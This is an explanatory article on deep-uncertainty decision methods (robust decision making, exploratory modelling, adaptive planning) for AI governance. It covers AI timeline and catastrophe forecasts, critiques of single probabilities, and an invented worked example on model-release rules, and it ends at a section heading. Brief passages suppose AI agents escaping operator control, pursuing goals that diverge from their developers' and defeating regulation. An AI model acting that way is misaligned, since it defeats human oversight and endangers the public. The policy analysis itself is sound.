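# Deep-uncertainty methods in AI governance and strategy

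## What deep uncertainty means and how its methods came to AI policy

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. Methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) help them look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across most or all of the futures they consider. A future here is a complete set of assumptions about everything the decision-maker does not control. Planners have used these methods on water supply, flood protection and climate policy for about two decades. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, there are many proposals to use them but very few computer studies that do.

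Ordinary risk comes with known odds. A life insurer cannot tell which of its forty-year-old customers will die this year, but its tables give the share who will, closely enough to set a price. A couple deciding whether to buy a house on a low-lying coast and live there for thirty years cannot get reliable odds for how high the sea will be by the end. Whether the town builds a wall, and whether insurers still cover the street, depends on what neighbours and future councils do. The couple may also disagree about whether living near the grandparents outweighs the money they could lose. More data would help with some of this, but probably not before they have to decide.

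A safety regulator is in a similar position when it decides how much of its budget to spend on the danger that AI agents escape their operators' control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office and the national safety institutes must divide limited resources among several risks, while nobody has adequately tested how today's safety techniques hold up when a system acts alone for long periods or adapts strategically. The paper concludes that governance cannot rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone. The insurer's method fails here because there is no record of past catastrophes to count.

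*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a brief from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as ignorance or disagreement about the model and the likelihoods. Fuller definitions add the value of outcomes. This addition matters for AI because two officials who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much delay to useful medical software is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of disaster.

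Analysts often grade uncertainty on five levels. At level 1, the outcome is practically certain. At level 2, the probabilities are known, which is what most people mean by risk. At level 3, analysts can rank futures by likelihood but cannot say how much likelier one is than another. At level 4, they can only list plausible futures, and at level 5 even the list is incomplete. Levels 4 and 5 count as deep uncertainty. The level of a given AI question is open to dispute, since many forecasters hold that a careful person can put a probability on almost anything.

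### Two orders of work

In most quantitative policy analysis, analysts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then recommend the policy that does best if that estimate is right. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and grant that it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they say, the parties may argue over projections and never get to discussing the policy, or they may adopt a policy that fails when the future turns out differently.

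The alternative is to start with a proposed policy, run a model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and identify the futures in which the policy fails. The parties no longer need to agree on a forecast first. Instead, they discuss which assumptions a person would have to believe to reject one option and choose another.

A worked example from outside AI shows the difference. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers dropped terrorism coverage for commercial property. In 2002 Congress passed a law that committed the government to paying part of the largest losses if insurers offered the coverage again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the question was whether it cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury started from a forecast. They had no way to represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so they assumed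 it would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Under that assumption, the law was a net cost.

RAND's analysts varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100 percent, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and ran their model on thousands of combinations. Whether the law saved money depended mostly on that share and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The law saved money over a very wide range of both. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

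Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate, but this is RAND's account of its own work, and many things influence a vote. The better-supported lesson is that the official verdict depended on a single assumption that many observers thought unrealistic, and the forecast-first procedure gave nobody a reason to examine it. RAND still used forecasts, but its analysts expressed the likelihood of an attack as a multiple of a commercial risk firm's estimate, then asked how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the answer.

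### From combat models to water and climate

The methods grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In the spring of 1982 a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied, and analysts knew what forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics asked what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody would trust. In 1993 Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, answered by distinguishing models that combine established facts into a substitute for the real world from exploratory models, which show what follows from each of many sets of assumptions without favouring any of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built a full approach to policy on that idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred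 Years* (2003), a RAND book on decisions whose effects reach decades ahead.

Water agencies were early users of these methods. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California wrote a long-range plan to raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later RAND tested it in 200 futures. In nearly 120 of them, total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate, which counted as missing the agency's goal. The plan failed only when three conditions occurred together: a fall in precipitation of 10 percent or more, a drop of at least 3 percent in rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency expected.

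An adaptive version of the plan kept the same early investments, but the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act when it passed a set size. This cut the number of bad cases to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and storage of surplus water, which left 25 bad cases. These counts of futures are not probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases does not have a 60 percent chance of failing, because the analysts chose which assumptions to vary and how far.

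*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares 100 different structures for the models that join the economy to the climate. Within each structure, it treats uncertain parameters as ordinary risk and averages over them to find the best policy, which yields 100 candidates. It does not average across structures, because there is no strong consensus on which is right. Instead, it measures each candidate's regret and picks the candidate whose worst regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a candidate's result in a given future and the result of the best policy for that future. According to the paper's title, the chosen policy cuts emissions faster. The design shows that an analyst can treat known odds and deep uncertainty differently within one problem.

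Four members of the DMDU family recur in writing about AI:

- Exploratory modelling means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, with no claim that any run is a prediction. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) locates its value in the whole collection of runs, the ensemble, which shows the conditions under which strategies succeed or fail.
- Robust decision making (RDM) is RAND's procedure for testing policies across an ensemble, finding where they fail and revising them.
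- Dynamic adaptive planning starts a basic policy now and prepares changes to it in advance. Planners monitor signposts, quantities that show which future is arriving, and start a prepared change when a signpost reaches a set value, the trigger.
- Adaptive pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, are maps of possible sequences of actions, marked with the points at which each action stops working and with the options still open from there.

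### What AI governance has to decide

Governments and AI companies have to decide when a new model may be released and to whom, who may use very large amounts of computing power, which chips and chip-making machines may cross borders, how to help workers whose jobs AI changes, and what commitments states should make to one another. Each of these decisions has the features of deep uncertainty, though the source of the uncertainty can differ.

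For export controls and international agreements, the uncertainty is about the model, since people cannot say even whether a measure helps or harms. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, a project proposal posted on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a China that is falling behind in AI. More Chinese capability might be good if China wants bargaining power to bring the United States to arms-control talks, but it is probably bad if China has no interest in talks. Likewise, the effect of an American lead depends on whether the United States uses it for safety or for domination. In policy on jobs, disagreement over values matters more. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, note that a guaranteed basic income moves wealth between classes and so creates winners and losers across a whole country, whereas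 a fight over safety standards stays largely among regulators, experts and business.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across most intellectual work, warns that decision-makers may have to make consequential decisions before the uncertainty resolves. It advises them to use forecasts to lay out a range of futures, not as estimates to optimise around. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that public agencies cannot base their governance on one forecast of AI progress through 2030.

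The number of possible combinations is another problem. Drescher imagines a think tank preparing for a Chinese move against Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. The proposal lists three kinds of attack (a blockade of chip exports, a blockade of the supplies the factories need, or an invasion) and four outcomes for the factories (the company destroys them, soldiers defend them, China captures them intact, or production stops because the staff stay home). The US may or may not have built up chip production at home, stockpiled chips, or offered residence to TSMC's engineers. The Dutch government may or may not agree to restrict exports by ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. That gives 3 × 4 × 2³ × 2, or 192 futures, without considering who is US president. Drescher infers that a handful of scenarios written by experts cannot adequately cover these possibilities, and rightly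 calls this an assumption worth testing, because a few well-chosen scenarios would be enough if most of the 192 futures call for the same response.

### Who proposed the methods for AI

Perry and Uuk's 2019 essay laid groundwork for these methods more than it proposed them. It called for a field of study devoted to how AI policies get made, because the legislative process can distort a good idea or make it work against its purpose. Their example is a hypothetical law to set up a surveillance system that prevents superintelligence. They ask whether the system would still do that after the law passed through Congress and the agencies, and whether its mission would expand over time. Drescher quotes them as asking for strategy that is "robust but also flexible enough to survive changing political conditions", and reads this as a description of what RDM and dynamic adaptive planning offer together.

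The first explicit case for the toolkit in this chronology is Max Reddel's two-part series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, which grew out of a talk at a Berlin conference in 2022 and is written for AI governance researchers who want computational tools. The first post introduces the methods, and the second applies them to AI and sketches two simulations in which companies, regulators and users interact, one about fairness and one about existential risk. Reddel calls the sketches very rough and preliminary and gives no results.

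Interest in these methods grew from 2025. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) restated the general case for using them in a fast-changing world and suggested that they might repair broken conversations among experts, officials and the public. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) called simulation one of the most neglected tools in AI governance and proposed using it to test regulatory ideas before putting them into force.

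*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) applies RDM to the documents in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will then apply. Mengesha argues that these policies assume prevention will work, and that planning that starts from forecasts leaves them brittle when it does not. Companies and governments that cannot agree on the odds of a disaster could still tell one another in advance what each would do, and Mengesha proposes a public registry for such plans. Like Reddel's series, the paper offers a design without computed results. It uses RDM as a way of thinking, and nobody has yet run the proposed registry, or the policies it would hold, through an ensemble of futures.

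Drescher's proposal followed on June 17, 2026, and contains the plainest statement of the gap. Drescher had seen growing interest in modelling AI scenarios, but most of it was broad and illustrative. Drescher had seen no computational exploratory modelling, and no modelling of the practical choices that a single organisation faces. Drescher proposes an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, and possibly a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Drescher sees no major hurdle in applying a proven method to a new field. This is optimistic, because a water agency can build a model on records of rainfall and demand, while AI governance has little comparable data. Of the risks that Drescher lists, the most serious seems to be that think tanks sharing one base model would all have the same blind spots.

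The remark about the gap is one informed person's observation, not the result of a systematic search. It also needs qualifying, because RAND had already applied its methods to the question of when to allow automated vehicles on the road. The remark appears to hold for release rules, compute and the control of general-purpose systems, and no study published by early October 2026 clearly fills the gap. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which appeared a few weeks before the proposal, comes closest. It uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate AI policy scenarios in bulk, but these scenarios are prose, so the work is closer to written scenarios than to a model whose assumptions an analyst can vary one by one.

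*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) makes a further proposal, which starts from governments' existing lists of the capabilities they need in an emergency. Working through a broad set of AI crises would identify far more capabilities than any government can afford, so the paper would favour those that are useful in many futures and those that offer low-cost protection against the worst. It suggests RDM as a suitable way to choose. Officials would repeat the exercise whenever monitored conditions reached signposts agreed beforehand.

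## The dispute over using a single probability of AI outcomes

Whether AI governance needs methods for deep uncertainty depends partly on whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI disaster well enough to act on it. A point probability, a single number such as "10% by 2030", would let a government treat the danger as ordinary risk. Forecasters publish many such numbers, and their critics want them kept out of policy. Both sides rely on surveys, forecasting models and argument, but neither has shown that its approach leads to better choices on an actual AI policy.

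### How far the forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April 20 to May 11. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If most of the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for the year of agreement is 2050, with a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039.

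The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, uses other milestones and expects them much sooner. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

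In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues substantially changed their forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They were responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had been given unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. According to the update, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This means a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

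That last milestone is close to the panel's definition of AGI. The panel's answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent). Some of the gap exists because the panel answered before METR's report, and some because of the panel's cost limit and its requirement that most members agree. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about AI progress itself.

People who read the same news in November also differed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that AI does far worse on messy work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can grade. Naam and METR used data from different companies, so both could be right about what they measured.

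Forecasts of harm vary even within one survey. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which collected answers from May 19 to June 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The panel gave estimates under two assumptions about progress to 2030: a slow case, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid case, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

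| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the probability of a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 62 percent by 2050. A minister who asks for the experts' probability of an AI disaster could therefore be told 0.08 percent or 62 percent, depending on the date, the pace of progress and the size of the disaster.

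### The case against a single number

The best-known criticism of such probabilities is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They object to governments using these forecasts to justify restrictions, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, deprives people and firms of tools they use, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy owes those users reasons that do not rest on a controversial belief.

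One way a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction caused by AI is with a record of similar events, but no such record exists. The proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide little evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from today's AI would probably give a very low risk, but the estimate would be for a different technology from the one that might cause extinction.

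A reliable theory can also justify a probability estimate. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

Probabilities of AI outcomes have to rest on judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert finished at a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

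A forecaster who cannot give reasons for a forecast might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment in which forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1 percent, so G overstates every danger less likely than that. One way to tell them apart is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened.

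G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G differs from F on only a fraction ε of events. G loses about ε on each of those, so the average gap over all events is about ε². Chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, so detecting the gap takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ events, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the gap shrinks to about ε³ and the number of events needed rises to a trillion.

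These totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation puts the total at about a hundred thousand under either score. That is still far beyond any real forecaster's record on comparable questions, so the conclusion stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for overestimating a rare event, so an unsure forecaster does best to guess too high rather than too low. This part of their case is more speculative, because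 they set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

Lempert objects to prediction on broader grounds. He argues that when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He wants experts to bring several models instead of one, and to work out policies together with the people affected. A well-supported probability would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, but Lempert would still worry about what happens when it turns out wrong, or when one side in a dispute rejects it.

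### What the defenders of probabilities reply

Forecasters first reply that every decision involves weighing the odds. A ministry that declines to restrict a dangerous model acts as though the danger is too small to justify restricting it, whether or not an official wrote down a number. Writing the number down lets others challenge it. Analysts who test policies across an ensemble of futures also give some outcomes more weight than others through the futures they choose to include.

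Aryeh Englander raised a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay. They claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is as hard to estimate as they maintain. They leave the argument for that claim to a later essay, so this one alone supports equal doubt about imposing restrictions and going without them.

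The defenders' other main argument is that people can score a stated probability and correct it. The AI Futures Project provides an unusually clear example. Even the most aggressive version of its August model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. When METR's report implied a factor of about 1.7, Lifland and colleagues said publicly that the result was surprising given the model, listed possible reasons and changed their forecasts. People can't score an ensemble of model runs this way, because the runs are not predictions.

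The example has two weaknesses as a defence of extinction probabilities. The failed forecast was about a milestone that people could observe within three months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of milestones. Outsiders also cannot fully check the evidence behind the correction. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

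Forecasts can also be misreported. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post announcing its expert panel, at first stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A forecaster could expect 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" while thinking the scenario itself almost impossible. After critics noticed the error, the institute revised the post and its report. Opponents of single probabilities can argue that the published figure misled readers, and supporters can argue that publishing it let readers find the error.

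Forecasters also point out that a probability can come with a range. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so readers can put little weight on its estimate of "about twice". Zvi shows how a forecaster can use a probability to reach something close to a demand for a robust policy. From a chance of a little under one half, he concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it counts on the decisive events coming in 2027 and has no fallback.

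Decision-makers still have to turn a range of probabilities into a decision, and the result can depend on how they do it. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent and warned that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Suppose nine experts say 0.1 percent and a tenth says 20 percent. The median is 0.1 percent and the average is about 2.1 percent. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss depends on the average, so the tenth expert largely determines it. Bates's warning applies to summarizing what most experts believe, but it does not remove the tenth expert's effect on the expected loss.

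### Mapping the disagreement

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to address the complaint that nobody shows where the numbers come from. Its researchers mapped the hypotheses on which arguments about AI risk depend and showed how the answer to one affects another. In the longer term, they planned to turn the map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities for the individual hypotheses, and users could replace any of them with their own. The model would then use Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing values for the uncertain inputs and calculating their effects through the map. The results would include the probabilities that transformative AI arrives by a given date, that a given catastrophe happens, and that a given safety approach prevents it. Because the quantitative part was only planned, MTAIR counts as a proposal rather than a completed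 computer study.

In an invented example of such a model, a catastrophe requires that powerful AI arrives by 2040, that its goals diverge from its developers' goals, and that people fail to stop it. Anna gives these steps probabilities of 70, 20 and 30 percent, each assuming the step before it has happened, which multiply to 4.2 percent. Ben gives 40, 5 and 10 percent, which multiply to 0.2 percent.

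Anna's result falls to about 1 percent if she adopts only Ben's view of the goals, and to 2.4 percent if she adopts only his view of when AI arrives. Their disagreement about goals therefore matters more than their disagreement about timing, which is useful to know before spending money on research.

An analyst using robust decision making (RDM) would also look for the assumptions that divide Anna and Ben, but would then keep each person's assumptions as a separate future. MTAIR instead planned to calculate its probabilities from either a subset or a weighted average of expert opinions. Averaging gives an official one figure to act on, but it hides the experts' disagreement about the model. A hypothesis missing from the map also gets a probability of zero, even though nobody decided that it should. RDM has the same problem with futures that nobody thought to include.

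### When the disagreement changes the decision

A short calculation shows whether a dispute over probabilities matters for a particular policy. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L and has probability p if the government does nothing. A policy costs c and removes a share e of the expected loss. Its expected benefit is p × e × L, so the policy pays when

p > c / (eL).

Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 percent of a 500-unit loss. It breaks even if the probability of the loss is 1 / (0.2 × 500), or 1 percent. If experts' estimates range from 2 to 30 percent, the policy is worthwhile under all of them, and spending another year narrowing the range would not change the decision. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 20 percent, the policy is worthwhile under only some of them, and the forecasts alone cannot settle whether to adopt it.

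Whether the Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities of catastrophe exceed this threshold depends on the period considered. Up to 2030, the probability is no higher than 1 percent under either slow or rapid progress. By 2050, it equals the threshold under slow progress and is well above it under rapid progress, and by 2100 it is above the threshold under both. Officials who agreed on every figure in the table could still disagree about the policy if they had different periods in mind, and c would have to cover the cost over the whole period chosen.

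The test also treats p as the only quantity in dispute, although c, e and L may be just as uncertain. If the policy might remove between 5 and 40 percent of the loss, the break-even probability ranges from 4 percent down to 0.5 percent. If people cannot agree whether a policy helps or harms, as with the export controls on China discussed earlier, e may be negative, and then no probability of disaster justifies the cost.

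It also assumes that e does not depend on p. A pessimist who puts the probability of disaster at 30 percent may believe that superintelligent systems would defeat almost any regulation, so that the policy removes only 0.5 percent of the loss. The expected benefit is then 0.75 units, too little to justify the policy, so the pessimist rejects it. An optimist who puts the probability at only 2 percent but trusts the policy to remove 20 percent of the loss expects a benefit of 2 units and supports it.

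The quantity p needs a baseline, the chance of disaster if nobody adopts the policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this baseline is clear for an asteroid, which comes whether or not anyone prepares, but unclear for AI. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so a world with no safety effort is unrealistic. Two forecasters may give different values of p because they assume different amounts of ordinary safety work.

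Finally, the test considers a single yes-or-no choice by a decision-maker who cares only about average results. It leaves out waiting for better evidence, acting in stages, and picking a different policy. The last omission matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the formula, such a policy has a cost of zero or less once its ordinary benefits are counted, so it passes at any probability as long as it does not increase the danger. Englander asked that policies also do well if the risk is high, which can conflict with doing good if the risk is negligible.

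An alternative to the policy above is free but removes only 2 percent of the loss. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the free policy gains 0.01 units and the costly one loses 0.9, so choosing the costly policy carries a regret of about 0.9. At 20 percent, the free policy gains 2 units and the costly one gains 19, so choosing the free policy carries a regret of 17. The free policy is never worse than doing nothing, but it can be much worse than the costly policy.

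## Robust decision making, step by step

A government that cannot settle how likely an AI disaster is may still have to decide when a developer can release a powerful new model. Nobody has yet published a robust decision making (RDM) study of that decision, so the example below uses invented numbers, and the completed studies mentioned alongside it come from water, energy and climate policy.

An RDM study has six steps. Analysts frame the decision, sample futures, run every policy in every future, calculate regret, find the conditions under which a policy fails, and revise the policy and repeat. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, officials and other participants set the goals together at the start and revisit them after seeing results.

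### Framing the decision

RAND analysts sort the parts of a decision under four letters, XLRM:

- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the things that matter but that the decision-maker does not control. For a release rule, these include the pace of AI progress, the damage a model could do in the wrong hands, the share of its dangerous abilities that a test would miss, and the date when a foreign competitor will release something similar.
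- L stands for policy levers, the things the decision-maker can set. A government can choose who tests the model, how long they get, which results block release, and whether the first users must be vetted.
- R stands for relations, the rules that turn a set of uncertainties and levers into results. They usually take the form of a computer model.
- M stands for measures of success, such as harm prevented, benefits lost to delay, and the number of companies that can afford to comply.

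Whether a factor counts as an outside uncertainty or a lever depends on who is deciding. A competitor's release date is an outside uncertainty for one national government, but governments negotiating a joint rule could treat it as a lever.

A deliberately crude relation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the loss from a release policy is

loss = H × m × (1 − d) + b × t

where H is the damage the model's dangerous abilities could cause, m is the share of those abilities that testing misses, d is the share of the damage that society's defences prevent, b is the benefit lost for each month of delay, and t is the number of months that testing takes. Let d be one half and b be 5 units a month. The developer's own tests miss 40 percent of the dangerous abilities and add no delay, so the loss is 0.2 × H. An independent test misses 20 percent and takes three months, so the loss is 0.1 × H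 + 15.

The two losses are equal when H is 150, and the independent test is better when H is higher. Two officials could agree on the formula and still choose different policies because one puts H at 100 and the other at 300. If they also disagree about d or m, the break-even value of H changes too, and it soon becomes easier to have a computer try the combinations.

The formula also makes a value judgment when it adds damage and delay, because it sets how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a unit of damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis copes badly with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify, both of which are central to decisions about the most capable models. RDM does not require a single total, so analysts can report harm, delay and compliance cost separately and let officials see the trade-offs. The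 example below uses one score per policy only to keep the arithmetic short.

### Sampling the futures

After listing the uncertainties, the analysts give each one a range. The doubling time for the length of tasks AI systems can complete might run from 2 to 12 months, and the share of dangerous abilities that an independent test misses might run from 0 to 60 percent. A future is a set of values, one from each range.

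Testing every combination of values quickly becomes impractical. Six uncertainties with ten values each make a million futures, and testing three policies in each future would take three million model runs. Random draws need fewer runs, but they tend to bunch together and leave parts of an uncertainty's range empty.

Latin hypercube sampling avoids the bunching. To draw five futures, the analyst cuts each range into five equal slices, takes one value from every slice, and pairs the values across uncertainties at random. Doubling times of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 months, one from each two-month slice, might be paired with missed shares of 41, 8, 55, 20 and 30 percent. The five futures then cover both ranges from end to end. Five purely random draws would land in five different slices of one range less than 4 percent of the time. To draw 1,000 futures, the analyst cuts each range into 1,000 slices.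 Adding an uncertainty does not require more futures.

The method guarantees good coverage of each uncertainty on its own, but not of every combination. Suppose a release policy fails only when three separate quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. That combination makes up a thousandth of the space, so an ensemble of 1,000 futures contains one such case on average, and more than a third of such ensembles would contain none. A water planner may be able to accept that risk, but somebody looking for rare routes to an AI catastrophe should draw far more futures or have a computer search for bad ones.

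Analysts can also throw out futures that conflict with the historical record. An early RAND climate study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts kept only futures in which the model reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, then had an algorithm pick a set as varied as possible. This left 1,611 futures. Although all of them fit the past, their projected emissions for the middle of the century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

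### Running the policies and calculating regret

The model then runs each policy in each future and stores the results. The table below uses four futures instead of a full ensemble, combining slow or fast AI progress with a mild or severe hazard. The scores, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), are invented and do not come from the loss formula above. The third policy pauses any model above a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

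| Invented score (regret in brackets) | Slow progress, mild hazard | Fast progress, mild hazard | Slow progress, severe hazard | Fast progress, severe hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | 90 (0) | 100 (0) | 70 (0) | 0 (45) | 45 |
| Independent test before release | 80 (10) | 75 (25) | 65 (5) | 25 (20) | 25 |
| Pause above a capability threshold | 50 (40) | 40 (60) | 60 (10) | 45 (0) | 60 |

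Relying on the developer's own tests gets useful products to people quickly, and when progress is slow the developer has time to notice most problems. When progress is fast and the hazard severe, those tests miss something disastrous. The independent test catches some of what the developer misses, but it delays release somewhat, which matters most when progress is fast. The pause gives up a lot of benefit in every future but does best in the worst one, though it scores only 45 there because foreign developers carry on.

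To calculate regret, the analyst finds the best score in each column and subtracts each policy's score from it.

With fast progress and a severe hazard, the pause has the best score, 45. The developer's own tests score 0, a regret of 45, and the independent test scores 25, a regret of 20. Across all the scenarios, the largest regret is 45 for the developer's own tests, 25 for the independent test and 60 for the pause. Minimax regret, the rule used in the comparison of 100 climate-economy models, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the independent test. Other robustness rules can rank the same scores differently.

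The independent test is not the best policy in any of the four futures, so an official who chose the best policy for the future they thought most likely would never pick it. RDM can favor it because a policy that comes a close second in every future tends to have low regret. This is the main practical difference between RDM and planning around a single forecast, and it does not depend on these particular numbers.

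Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Without the pause, the best score in the last column is 25, and the developer's own tests and the independent test tie with a largest regret of 25. Adding the pause breaks the tie in favour of the independent test, even though the rule then rejects the pause. A lobbyist can therefore change the recommendation by getting an extreme option onto the list or keeping one off it, without changing any estimates.

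RDM analysts usually then ask how likely a future would have to be for a given policy to be the right choice, as they did in the terrorism insurance study. In the climate study, they drew a map with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that new technologies would spread slowly on the other. Taxes alone did better where both probabilities were low, but taxes combined with subsidies did better everywhere else, and by larger margins.

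The same calculation works for the release table. Suppose an official wants the highest average score and treats the three futures other than the worst one, fast progress with a severe hazard, as equally likely as one another. The independent test then has the highest average only if the probability of the worst future is between about 35 and 54 percent. Below that range the official should rely on the developer's own tests, and above it the official should choose the pause.

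Choosing the independent test by minimax regret therefore amounts to acting as if the worst future were quite likely, which few of the forecasters surveyed in the previous section would accept. But the 35 percent threshold depends partly on the scale. Scoring a disaster 0 against a best of 100 makes it roughly as bad as losing the whole benefit of a new product. If the developer's own tests scored −500 in the worst future instead, the independent test would overtake them once that future was about 2.5 percent likely. A cautious official and a relaxed one would then disagree mostly about how bad the disaster is, and they might not notice this if the table only showed scores from 0 to 100.

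### Finding the conditions of failure

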